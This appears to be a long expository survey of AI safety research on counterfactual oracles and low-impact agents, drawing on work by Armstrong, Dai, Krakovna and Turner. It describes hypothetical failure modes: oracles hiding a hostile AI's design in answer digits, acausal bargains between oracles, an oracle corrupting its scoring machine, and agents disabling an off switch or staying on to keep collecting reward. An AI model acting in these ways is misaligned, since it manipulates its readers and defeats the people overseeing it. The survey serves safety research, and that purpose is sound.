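A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so its prediction can be wrong once people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would otherwise have made 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but once people read that answer, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A self-confirming answer would be 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for the answers nobody read and stayed above zero for the others.

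If an oracle can predict both with and without assuming an erasure, people can measure this effect by comparing the two predictions, as Armstrong (2019) suggested in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*. A large difference, such as 6 against 10.5, would suggest that reading the answer could change the outcome a lot.

People sometimes ask a question hoping that the answer will turn out wrong. Holtman points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) that someone who asks about future risks hopes to prevent them. A counterfactual oracle can predict many complaints about a faulty product even if the prediction leads the maker to fix the fault. An oracle whose answer had to remain correct after people read it would have to find a problem that they couldn't or wouldn't prevent.

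The oracle also learns slowly. If the device erases 1 answer in 100, people have to ask roughly 100 questions to get one scored answer. Each erasure withholds an answer somebody wanted, and people then have to wait for the actual outcome. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment even though the oracle's answer is hidden, or there will be nothing to compare the answer with.

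Holtman's variant loses no answers, because the erasures happen only in the system's planning model. The system then depends on that model to predict correctly what would happen if nobody read an answer, and there are no real erasures to test its predictions against.

In 2019 Armstrong offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual design used it to speed up difficult human work. For example, people could ask what a research team would write over the next year if the oracle's answer were erased. Usually they would get the work at once, but if the answer was erased, the team would have to do the work itself.

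### Erasure as a training method

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explained the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, a system learns by comparing its answers with correct ones, called labels. In Dai's version, a random choice made after the system answers decides whether it will learn from that question. If it will, nobody sees the answer until the label is recorded, so the answer can't affect the label.

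Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* had already described the advantage of choosing the training questions at random. If the system can't tell which questions will count for training, good behaviour on those questions should carry over to the rest. The system also keeps learning while people use it, so it can adapt as the world changes.

If the oracle receives a reward of 0 for 99 of every 100 answers, a learning algorithm may treat good answers as failures, a practical problem raised in the discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles*. Dai's version resolves this by skipping the learning step for answers that people read, instead of recording a zero.

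Christiano also asked Armstrong whether erasures were needed at all. An ordinary predictor fits a function to past data and doesn't search for answers that will influence people. Armstrong called such a predictor a backward-facing oracle, and at first thought it would generally still work when people read its predictions.

He argued that such a predictor might drift to a self-confirming answer but was unlikely to land on a manipulative one. Suppose that when people read a prediction z, the outcome is z². Both 0 and 1 are self-confirming, but a predictor that outputs 0.9 will get an outcome of 0.81, lower its next prediction and end up near 0. A number whose digits encode a manipulative message is even harder to reach by drifting, because changing almost any digit ruins the message.

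Dai objected that a more capable system wouldn't have to find such a number by chance, because it could work out from other data that the number would confirm itself. Armstrong then withdrew the argument. He wrote that there are smoother routes to manipulation, that all self-confirming oracles have problems, and that these problems don't divide neatly into manipulation and harmless error.

His original post had already described one such problem. Suppose predictions of 0.71 and −0.71 are both self-confirming, and that by chance the first few outcomes are high at even hours and low at odd hours. A predictor that assumes the hour is the cause will predict 0.71 at even hours and −0.71 at odd ones, and people's reactions will make it right each time. In the model with predictions from −5 to 5, Armstrong also tested an oracle that predicted the average of past outcomes. It settled at 4, with a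 loss of 16, in 69.3% of 1,000 runs, and got stuck at −5 in the rest. The counterfactual oracle used the same method but learned only from erasures, and settled at 1.

### What the causal diagrams prove

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyses the design with diagrams in which an arrow from one thing to another means the first influences the second. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another runs from there to the reward, so the oracle can raise its reward by changing the world.

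In a causal diagram of a counterfactual oracle, no arrow leads to the reward when people read the answer, because the reward is then always 0. After an erasure, no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore either gains nothing by influencing the world or cannot influence it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw the real world beside the world without readers, and only the latter affects the reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) later defined an "instrumental control incentive", which an agent has if it can influence its own utility through some variable. They also proved a rule for finding such incentives in a diagram.

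These conclusions hold if the diagram includes every relevant arrow. The counterfactual oracle's diagrams show one oracle, one question and one reward. They leave out other oracles, later questions and anyone who might interfere with the outcome after an erasure, and researchers found failures involving each of these omissions.

### Other oracles' answers

An erasure hides only one oracle's answer. If another oracle has answered the same question, its prediction can still influence the outcome, which the design relies on erasure to prevent.

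In a post signed Rubi and Johannes, two researchers imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if its own answer is hidden, but it expects people to read the other oracle's answer.

Suppose both oracles predict the profit of the fictional company that would make 6 on its own, each has a 1% chance of erasure, and investors react to whichever answer they can see. If one oracle predicts 6, the other should predict about 7.8, because the company will make roughly that much when people read the 6. The first should then predict about 8.8, and so on until both settle near 10.4, which is almost the self-confirming answer of 10.5 that the erasures were supposed to prevent.

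Neither oracle gains anything by influencing its own readers, so the proof still holds for each of them. The failure shows a limit of the design that Armstrong and O'Rourke had partly foreseen. They warned against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this. The rules of Armstrong's *Contest* also allowed each oracle to run only once per episode and generally barred other oracles from working on the same problem.

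A laboratory that follows these rules can't make its competitors follow them. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that all oracles could use the same random number generator in the same way, so that their answers are hidden at the same time. If two oracles have independent erasures at 1%, both answers are hidden once in 10,000 questions, and 99% of each oracle's training examples are influenced by the other. With shared erasures, both are hidden once in 100 questions, and neither learns from the other. Competitors would have to agree on this and trust one another to do it.

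Answers can also leak between questions, because people who need a hidden answer are likely to ask again in different words, and the later answer may reveal the hidden one. Rubi and Johannes considered having the oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist, but people in that world would have a reason to build a similar oracle and ask it instead. Ruling out all oracles would make the imagined world very different from the real one, and nobody knows how to train for it. Rubi and Johannes also suggested having the oracle predict how people would react if a simple forecaster's fixed answer replaced its own, which avoids the loop.

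### Later questions

The argument for the design also assumes that the oracle optimizes only its score on the current question. An oracle that optimizes later scores could use the answers people read to raise those scores.

Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being erased before anyone reads it, an accurate answer scores 10 if erased, and the oracle expects 100 more questions. If it answers every question honestly, its expected score is 0.1 for the current question and 10 for the rest, a total of 10.1. A manipulative answer might score 0 now but persuade people to ask easier questions that score 20 each, which would raise the expected score for the rest to 20. This works only if people read the answer, so the expected total is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 10 = 19.9. The oracle therefore manipulates people, even though it is still rewarded only for answers nobody reads.

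Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly made separate tasks a condition of their claim, so this case doesn't refute it. The usual way to meet that condition is to train the oracle on one question at a time. In the discussion of Dai's post, Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising the reward within each episode. Dai added that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its current loss, should remove any tendency to accept a larger loss now in exchange for a smaller one later.

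Another commenter showed that scoring each question separately isn't always enough. Suppose an algorithm keeps a network unchanged after a success and replaces it with a random one after a failure. It scores one question at a time, but a network that influences later questions in its own favour will survive longest. Gradient descent doesn't work like this, although evolutionary methods might. The researcher Evan Hubinger thought that even ordinary training could produce a system whose goals extend to later episodes, if such systems are simpler or easier to find.

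### Bargains between oracles

Armstrong's *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a more serious problem. Two counterfactual oracles, possibly answering quite different questions, each hide the design of a hostile AI in the least important digits of their answer. If people read one answer and build the AI, it takes control and ensures that the oracle whose answer was erased gets a perfect score.

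If each oracle has a 1% chance of erasure and an honest answer scores 0.5 out of 1, each oracle's expected score for honesty is 0.005. If both send the message, one oracle's answer is nearly always public when the other's is erased, so each oracle's expected score rises to about 0.01.

An oracle that considers only the effects of its own answer gains nothing by sending such a message, because the message works only when people read it, and the oracle's own reward is then 0. But two oracles with the same program might each reason that the other will make the same choice. Either both then send the message or neither does, and both do better if they send it. Philosophers and AI researchers call such cooperation acausal, because neither oracle's decision causes the other's.

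Making an oracle reason causally doesn't prevent the bargain if someone else's oracle reasons differently. The other oracle can commit to sending a message that creates an AI that rewards the first oracle only if it sends its own half. The first oracle treats this commitment as a fact about the world, so it sends its half too.

A commenter described a version that involves no strategy. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, and both forecasts encode the same hostile AI. If the crop forecast is erased, people read the share price forecast and build the AI, which then makes crop yields match the erased forecast. The reverse happens if the share price forecast is erased. Each forecast is accurate when erased, so an oracle that simulates the world without its own answer could produce it.

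Armstrong proposed a decision rule to prevent such bargains. The oracle first supposes that it, and every copy or simulation of it, gives a default answer, such as a blank one. It works out what other oracles would do in response, then chooses its own best answer. Another oracle gains nothing by offering it a bargain, because it will act as if the offer had never been made. But the rule can make the oracle misjudge others that anticipate its real answer. Armstrong also warned that an agent with this rule would design a successor without it. An opponent might also pretend that it was always going to send its message.

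This case refutes the claim as Armstrong and O'Rourke stated it, at least for oracles that reason this way. Each oracle can treat its question as a separate task, and nobody has to ask the same question twice. The precautions in the 2017 paper therefore don't rule out the bargain, and Armstrong himself wrote that this kind of reasoning breaks the design. Nobody has shown that any trained system would reason like this.

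### Messages from the world without readers

Even a single oracle may cause harm if someone hostile gains control of the outcome after an erasure. Dai listed this among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved.

Suppose people ask the oracle for a company's profit in ten years. If the answer is erased, a hostile AI might come to power by then and set the recorded profit to any number it chooses. That number would be the oracle's most accurate answer, and people would read it today in the much more likely case that the answer isn't erased. Armstrong gave the example of a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Its digits split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, which spell SUPERINT when converted to letters, a hint to build a superintelligence. A longer answer could contain a program.

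The oracle in this case treats each question separately and only reports what it expects to happen. Its scoring system may perfectly compare the answer with the recorded outcome. The hostile AI supplies the manipulation, and the oracle passes it on. The proof that the oracle has no incentive to manipulate people remains correct, but it does not follow that the oracle's answers are safe to read.

Commenters noted that oracles with overlapping time ranges could pass a message back step by step, from decades ahead to the present. One precaution is to stop using oracles for as long as the erased prediction covered, and to compensate users through a form of insurance. This breaks the chain, but a message could still travel back the length of one prediction. Asking only about the near future reduces that risk, because a hostile AI has less time to arise. The AI would also have to give up something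 in its own world to gain power in a world where the erasure never happened, and it might not be willing to.

### Which oracle the training produces

The arguments so far assume the oracle maximises a known reward. But training only selects a system that scores well on the training examples, and several kinds of system can do that.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected to Dai's account because the scoring system is a physical machine, and an oracle might find an answer that corrupts the machine even if no person reads the answer. Dai first replied that a program that only compares two numbers would be much harder to corrupt than a human reader. He then saw that one system might try to reduce the real difference between its answer and the label, while another might try to reduce the difference that the machine records. The two systems behave identically until one finds a way to corrupt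 the machine, so earlier scores can't distinguish them.

The system whose goal is based on the real difference isn't safe either, because it could try to escape and change the label. Dai concluded that designers need an oracle that acts as though it had no influence on the label even when it does. He called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and doubted that training would easily produce it.

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every effect of its own answers. They think a counterfactual oracle is safe only to the extent that it is consequence-blind, and that predicting a world where nobody reads its answer doesn't guarantee this. They compare a counterfactual oracle to someone who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight, and who may choose an answer that impresses their friends even though the question is about a fictional world.

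An oracle that didn't know it existed couldn't plan to influence anyone, but designers would have to remove all knowledge of the oracle from the system or its training data. The oracle might still infer that it exists just from knowing that machines can make predictions. Rubi and Johannes concluded that training is unlikely to produce a fully consequence-blind oracle by default, and that nobody knows how to make this more likely. They were more hopeful that ordinary training would produce an oracle that considers one question at a time, though current methods can't confirm that it has.

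The original result shows what follows if an oracle maximises a particular reward, without showing how to build one that does.

### Scoring predictions that people read

Other researchers have tried to keep predictions honest without hiding them. They call a prediction performative if making it changes the probability of the outcome. Proper scoring rules reward honesty when predictions have no influence, but Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that they can reward manipulation when predictions are performative.

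Suppose that when an expert predicts an event with probability p, the event's true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. A prediction of 50% is self-confirming and has an average squared error of 0.25. If the expert predicts 100%, the event becomes 90% likely and the average squared error falls to 0.1. The expert therefore gives a prediction it knows to be wrong, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Chan added audits to the model and found a simple class of scoring rules that removes this incentive.

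*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that with two possible outcomes and a known bound on the expert's influence, some scoring rules make the best prediction arbitrarily close to a self-confirming one. It also proves that no scoring rule can guarantee this with three or more outcomes. In the paper's simulations, predictions were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

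This work has a different aim from the counterfactual oracle. A self-confirming prediction is honest, because it matches what the expert believes will happen once people have read it, but it may still cause a bankruptcy. The counterfactual oracle's answer may be inaccurate about the world in which people read it, but the oracle has no incentive to steer them.

Some predictions become less likely to come true once people hear them. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely this is for a recognised oracle with significant influence on the market. Traders who act on a forecast might make it wrong, even if it would have been right had nobody heard it. A counterfactual oracle gives the same answer whether or not anyone hears it, because it leaves out how people react.

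Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition between predictors instead of erasures. Suppose a company asks how much profit it would make under a cautious plan and a risky one, then chooses one. A predictor that knows each plan's average profit has an expected squared error of 1 under the cautious plan and 16 under the risky one, so it has a reason to make the risky plan look bad. If two equally well-informed predictors each receive a score equal to the other's error minus their own, honest predictions give both an expected score of 0 under either plan, and neither gains by steering the choice.

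Because one predictor's gain is always the other's loss, they also can't both benefit from a bargain like the one Armstrong described. But the scores balance only if the predictors are equally well informed about each plan. A predictor with better information about the cautious plan would expect to win if the company chose it, so it might still have a reason to steer the company towards that plan.

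## Early impact penalties: measuring change in the world

Counterfactual oracles limit what an AI can gain by influencing its readers. Impact penalties are meant for AIs that act directly in the world, and limit what they can gain by changing it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) explains why designers might want such a penalty. A powerful AI told to filter the spam from an email account could succeed by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a woman's cancer could succeed by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Designers could add exceptions to the goal, but the list would have to grow with the AI's power. With an impact penalty, they instead keep the crude goal and penalize the AI for changing the world, hoping that "change little" is easier to define than "do nothing bad".

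### The price of change

Most proposals have the form

reward = goal − λ × distance from a baseline

The first term scores performance on the task. The baseline is the state from which the penalty measures change, and λ is the penalty per unit of distance from that state.

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in the way. Going around the vase earns a task reward of 8 and changes the world by 2. Going straight through earns a reward of 10 but breaks the vase, which changes the world by 10.

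| Plan | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round the vase | 7.8 | 6 | −2 |
| Rush through | 9 | 0 | −40 |

The robot goes around the vase when λ is between 0.25 and 4. It rushes through when λ is lower and does nothing when λ is higher.

A designer who doesn't know the useful range of λ could start high and lower it until the robot does something. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this may not be safe, because the range could be tiny or missing. If going round the vase changed the world by 8 instead of 2, lowering λ from 1.01 to 0.99 would switch the robot from doing nothing to rushing through. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that tuning in fixed steps can skip a useful range even when one exists. Recent work such as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable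 Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one the system keeps adjusting, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. To make that world possible, they send the "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the futures it expects if the signal got through with those it expects if the gas blocked it. As with the random erasure of an oracle's answers, the AI can't influence the gas, so it can't choose which cases go into the comparison.

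Any action at all moves atoms, so the two worlds will always differ in some way. To ignore trivial differences, the scheme describes each world only by its answers to a long list of varied questions. Examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same answers count as the same world. The list should run to millions or billions of questions, so that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of the answers. The AI estimates the probability of every possible set of answers, and the penalty is the largest difference it finds:

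R = max |P(answers | AI on) − P(answers | AI off)|

The AI works from its own estimates, so nobody has to take the measurements. Using probabilities also avoids penalizing the AI for some accidents. If an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a very close election, the effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so the probabilities barely change.

However, the maximum is a poor way to combine so many questions. Suppose that without the AI there are a million equally likely sets of answers, and that the AI's actions replace them with a million completely different ones, also equally likely. None of the original sets can still occur, yet the largest difference in probability is one in a million. Adding questions makes this worse by spreading the probability over more sets of answers. The sum of the differences would reflect the full change. Armstrong and Levinstein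 offered the maximum as only one possible measure. Among the others they proposed was how much data about the future an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on.

### Letting the wanted effects through

A penalty that blocks every large effect also blocks the useful ones. If an AI does anything noticeable, people will report and argue about it, and the news may influence economic policy or the development of later AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein saw this as the main problem with tuning λ, since there may be no setting that makes the AI both useful and low-impact, so they looked for ways to exempt the effects people want.

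The simplest exemption leaves the AI's message out of the comparison. The AI then has no reason to influence the world by other routes, but the message can be as dangerous as before.

A more careful version exempts only a particular result from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks when it is on, and a random device recommends one when it is off. A year later, people announce whether the recommended stock did best. The penalty compares worlds in which the AI was on and its stock did best with worlds in which the AI was off and the random pick did best. Picking the winner carries no penalty, but any further change does. The AI can make a lucky outcome more likely if that outcome could have happened without it.

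They suggest dividing the work between two AIs when the desired effect is very unlikely to happen by luck. In their example, Alice and Bob have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the second coordinate, so her answer has little impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, and the laser hits. Acting as though the other AI were off is a form of effective disbelief, and it works only while neither can see the other. If both were robots in the same room, each would have to explain away the robot beside it, and their behavior would be unpredictable.

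The paper ends with doubts about its method. An AI might alter the part of itself that estimates the probabilities, for example, or several low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. Making each AI indifferent to the others remedies the second problem, but Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch. They observe that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

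### The sushi and the vase

A badly chosen baseline gives the agent new reasons to misbehave, even when the measure of distance is good. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated this with small grid environments in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018).

An obvious baseline for an impact penalty is the state of the world when the agent starts work. In one test by Krakovna and her co-authors, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which is unrelated to the sushi. But once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent incurs a penalty. To avoid this, it takes the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and her co-authors call this interference. An agent with this baseline has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes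 that other people make.

Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that reason, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this comparison creates another problem, called offsetting. In a second test, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a change.

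Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step in which the world differs from the baseline, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent rescues the vase at once and leaves it alone, it gets 50 − 20 = 30. If it rescues the vase, collects the 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks and the world soon matches the baseline again. If that takes six steps, the agent gets 50 − 6 = 44, so it undoes the rescue.

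*Low impact*, Yudkowsky's article on the technical explainer website Arbital, gives a medical version. An AI told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible cures it, then kills enough other people to keep the world's annual deaths at their previous level. If its task is to paint every car pink, it may obscure people's vision so that nobody notices.

Arbital also describes more ambitious ways an AI could keep the world close to its baseline. The AI might alter its programmers so that they act as they would have without it, or build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. Doing nothing already brings the penalty to zero, so these projects are worthwhile only if they let the AI do its task with a smaller total penalty. But a capable AI with a valuable task might find that they reduce the total.

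The baseline can also hide a large effect. Two AIs might have the same task, with each ready to take over if the other stopped. Each can then reason that the work would get done without it, and calculate that it has almost no impact, however much the two change the world together. Armstrong was the first to notice this.

### One step at a time

Krakovna and colleagues credit Turner and his co-authors with the fix for offsetting, which is to reset the baseline at every step. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did through the previous step and then done nothing. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, the baseline includes an intact vase, so putting the vase back would be a new change with its own penalty. If the penalty is 1 per change, the agent scores 49 if it leaves the vase off the belt and 48 if it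 puts it back.

Comparing against a baseline only one step old misses slow effects, though. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent did anything in the last step. The agent therefore has to simulate two futures, one from its actual situation and one from the baseline, assuming that it does nothing further in either. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized as soon as it lets go. Turner's version compares the two futures at a single later time, while the 2018 paper compares them at every later step and gives less weight to more distant ones.

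### Counting what the agent can still reach

The distance measure caused a separate failure. Earlier safety methods often measured how hard it would be to return to a given state. An agent that has taken one irreversible action already receives the maximum penalty under such a measure, so it gets no larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues replaced this with relative reachability. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the average of γ^N when the agent takes the best route, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is a number up to 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

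d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

For example, suppose there are ten states, γ is 1, and the agent could reach all ten from the baseline. An action that leaves eight of them within reach has a penalty of 0.2, and one that leaves three has a penalty of 0.7. If neither action lets the agent return to the baseline state, both have a penalty of 1 under the older measure.

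The test used the box environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it to one side. Both moves are strictly irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box, but pushing it into the corner puts many more states out of reach.

The learning agents trained for 10,000 episodes under each combination of baseline and distance measure, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. These are some of the results, with γ at 0.99:

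| Penalty | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Difficulty of return, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

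An agent with no penalty kept the vase safe, so the inaction baseline caused the failure. The failure also depended on γ. With γ at 1, the agent left the rescued vase alone even under the inaction baseline, because it could still break the vase at any time and so had lost no options. With γ at 0.99, a broken vase was a few steps further away than in the baseline, and this slight loss was enough to make the agent put the vase back.

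The way the researchers chose λ favoured the penalties. For each penalty and environment, they tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on a measure of true performance, which the agent never saw. In the real world, a designer who needed a penalty probably couldn't calculate true performance, and so couldn't choose λ this way.

Another test had an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reached its goal. Under the baseline of inaction from the start, relative reachability did not stop the agent from disabling the switch, probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off and can then reach nothing, so an agent that stays on has lost no options by comparison. A version that penalized gains in reachability as well as losses did stop the agent from disabling the switch, but it also discourages improvements that people would want. The researchers did not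 run this test with their stepwise method, which assumed an environment without chance events.

### The open door

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the stepwise baseline still misses some delayed effects. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house.

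Suppose a broken vase carries a penalty of 5 and closing the door takes effort worth 1. When the agent opens the door, it simulates a future in which it does nothing more and the vase breaks, so it receives the penalty of 5. Closing the door afterwards does not cancel that penalty. Leaving the door open therefore scores −5 and closing it scores −6, so the agent leaves it open. Under the older baseline of inaction from the start, leaving it open would score −5 and closing it would score −1.

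Closing the door is a desirable form of offsetting. The stepwise baseline can't distinguish it from putting the vase back on the belt, so it removes the incentive for both. Putting the vase back undoes the agent's task, whereas closing the door only undoes a step the agent took to get to the shop.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start, and relied on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. Designers would reward the agent for every step in which the vase is intact, rather than once for the rescue. The penalty became a reward for keeping future tasks possible, but only those that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing. They proved that in an environment without chance events, an agent with this reward and no task can't do better than doing nothing,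 so it has no incentive to interfere.

Random events complicate the proof. Suppose a person who walks into the room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should let the accident happen in the 10% of cases where it would occur, and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. It therefore has to compare its actions with what would have happened on that occasion, just as the agent in the example of the coin and the arm had to keep the coin's actual result fixed. A simulator can replay the same random events, but nobody knows how to do this outside a simulator.

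Rewarding the agent at every step brings back the shutdown problem, as Lindner and colleagues point out. If the agent gets a reward of 3 a step for the intact vase and a penalty of 1 a step for differing from the baseline, it loses a net 20 when it is switched off ten steps early. That gives it a reason to stay on after its work is finished. The reward may also be large enough to make other side effects worthwhile, and many tasks have no clear point of completion. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still unsolved.

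All versions based on inaction also assume that doing nothing is harmless. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that the stepwise baseline then includes a wrecked car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would have to define a similar default for every kind of task.

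### Can a useful measure be neutral about human values?

An impact penalty was meant to work even if designers couldn't explain to an AI what people value. In 2019 the researcher Oliver Habryka wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner was developing a measure based on what an agent could achieve instead of on the state of the world. He responded with *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, which asked other researchers for their arguments.

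Daniel Filan answered that the heat from a running computer moves air molecules, which changes the weather, which changes when people travel, whom they meet and which children they have. An impact measure that ignores these effects but still counts a broken vase needs a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge it. Filan suspected that providing this description would take as much human input as teaching the AI human values, after which the penalty would be unnecessary. He called this more of an impression than a belief.

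Relative reachability can penalize a trivial change more than a serious one. Suppose a state consists of a vase, intact or broken, and one of 1,000 arrangements of dust, which makes 2,000 states. Breaking the vase puts 1,000 states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. A sneeze that rules out 900 arrangements of dust puts 1,800 states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.9. The gridworld tests could not reveal this problem because their designers had left out irrelevant details such as dust. The 2018 paper suggested giving more weight to states that people care about and learning the weights from human feedback, but the measure would then no longer be neutral.

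Neutral measures also penalize good and bad changes alike. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. If one reaction releases 2 kilograms of poison and another releases 5 kilograms of oxygen for the same output, the AI chooses the poison. Raising λ doesn't help, because the AI keeps preferring the poison until the penalty is so high that it closes the plant.

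Krakovna agreed with much of this in the 2019 discussion. She worried most that things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules, would dominate a neutral measure. An AI that couldn't perceive molecules would ignore them, but it might also overlook poisonous gas in a room. She thought it might be impossible for a measure to be both useful and fully neutral.

But she argued that neutrality was the wrong test, because a measure is worth having if it is easier to build than a complete account of human values. Her example was a method that infers what people care about from how they have already arranged their surroundings. This standard is reasonable, but Krakovna and colleagues themselves identified a weakness in the example. The method uses the starting state as its baseline, so they expected it to interfere with other people's actions, as in the sushi test.

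Rohin Shah, quoted by another participant, thought it would be hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the AI able to do useful work. He expected the first two aims to conflict strongly with the third, and thought that researchers had not yet faced this. Wei Dai considered a measure that would prevent only catastrophes. An AI limited in this way could still do a good deal of ordinary harm, so people could not use it to invent a better widget and would have to reserve it for tasks important enough to justify the damage.

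Exempting the consequences of the task doesn't avoid the need for value judgments either. If an AI paints people's cars pink, they will notice, and if it uses self-replicating paint, the paint will spread. Both are consequences of the task. Arbital suggests that the first is typical of ways to paint a car and the second is unusual, but it also gives a counterexample to this test. An AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant should prevent any release of radioactivity, not aim for a typical amount. Naiff and Goel (2023) still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive in *Low-impact agency*.

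Both Arbital and Lindner and colleagues propose a more modest use for an impact measure. The AI would use it to decide when to consult people, rather than to deduct a penalty from the reward, and those people would judge whether a large effect was good or bad. The AI at the chemical plant would have to report both the poison and the oxygen. But the measure would still have to rank a broken vase above a sneeze, or the operators would spend their time reviewing trivial effects.

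## Attainable utility preservation and the subagent loophole

Turner proposed to penalise only changes in what the agent is able to do. This measure ignores most of the physical changes that troubled Filan. A robot's waste heat may alter the weather, but the robot can still make widgets or clean floors about as well as before. Breaking the factory's machinery would be penalised because the robot could no longer do so.

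Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) named the method attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency*. They observed that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and wrecking equipment hampers many kinds of production. An agent that stays able to pursue a few randomly chosen goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. The designers can then correct a faulty goal before the damage is permanent.

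### How the penalty works

The attainable utility of a goal is the total reward an agent could expect for that goal if it pursued it as well as possible from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The designer supplies n extra goals, called auxiliary goals, alongside the task. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in situation s. Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i after that action, and Q_i(s, ∅) is its value if the agent does nothing for one step. The penalty is λ times the average absolute difference between Q_i(s, a) and Q_i(s, ∅) across the auxiliary goals. The 2019 version divides the sum of these differences by the total attainable utility after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.

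Suppose a factory robot has to deliver a crate. Its auxiliary goals are making widgets and keeping the floor clean, and λ is 1.

| Action | Task reward | Attainable utility, widgets | Attainable utility, clean floor | Average change | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round the machinery | 8 | 19 | 10 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Push through and break it | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
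| Take over the factory | 12 | 40 | 30 | 20 | −8 |

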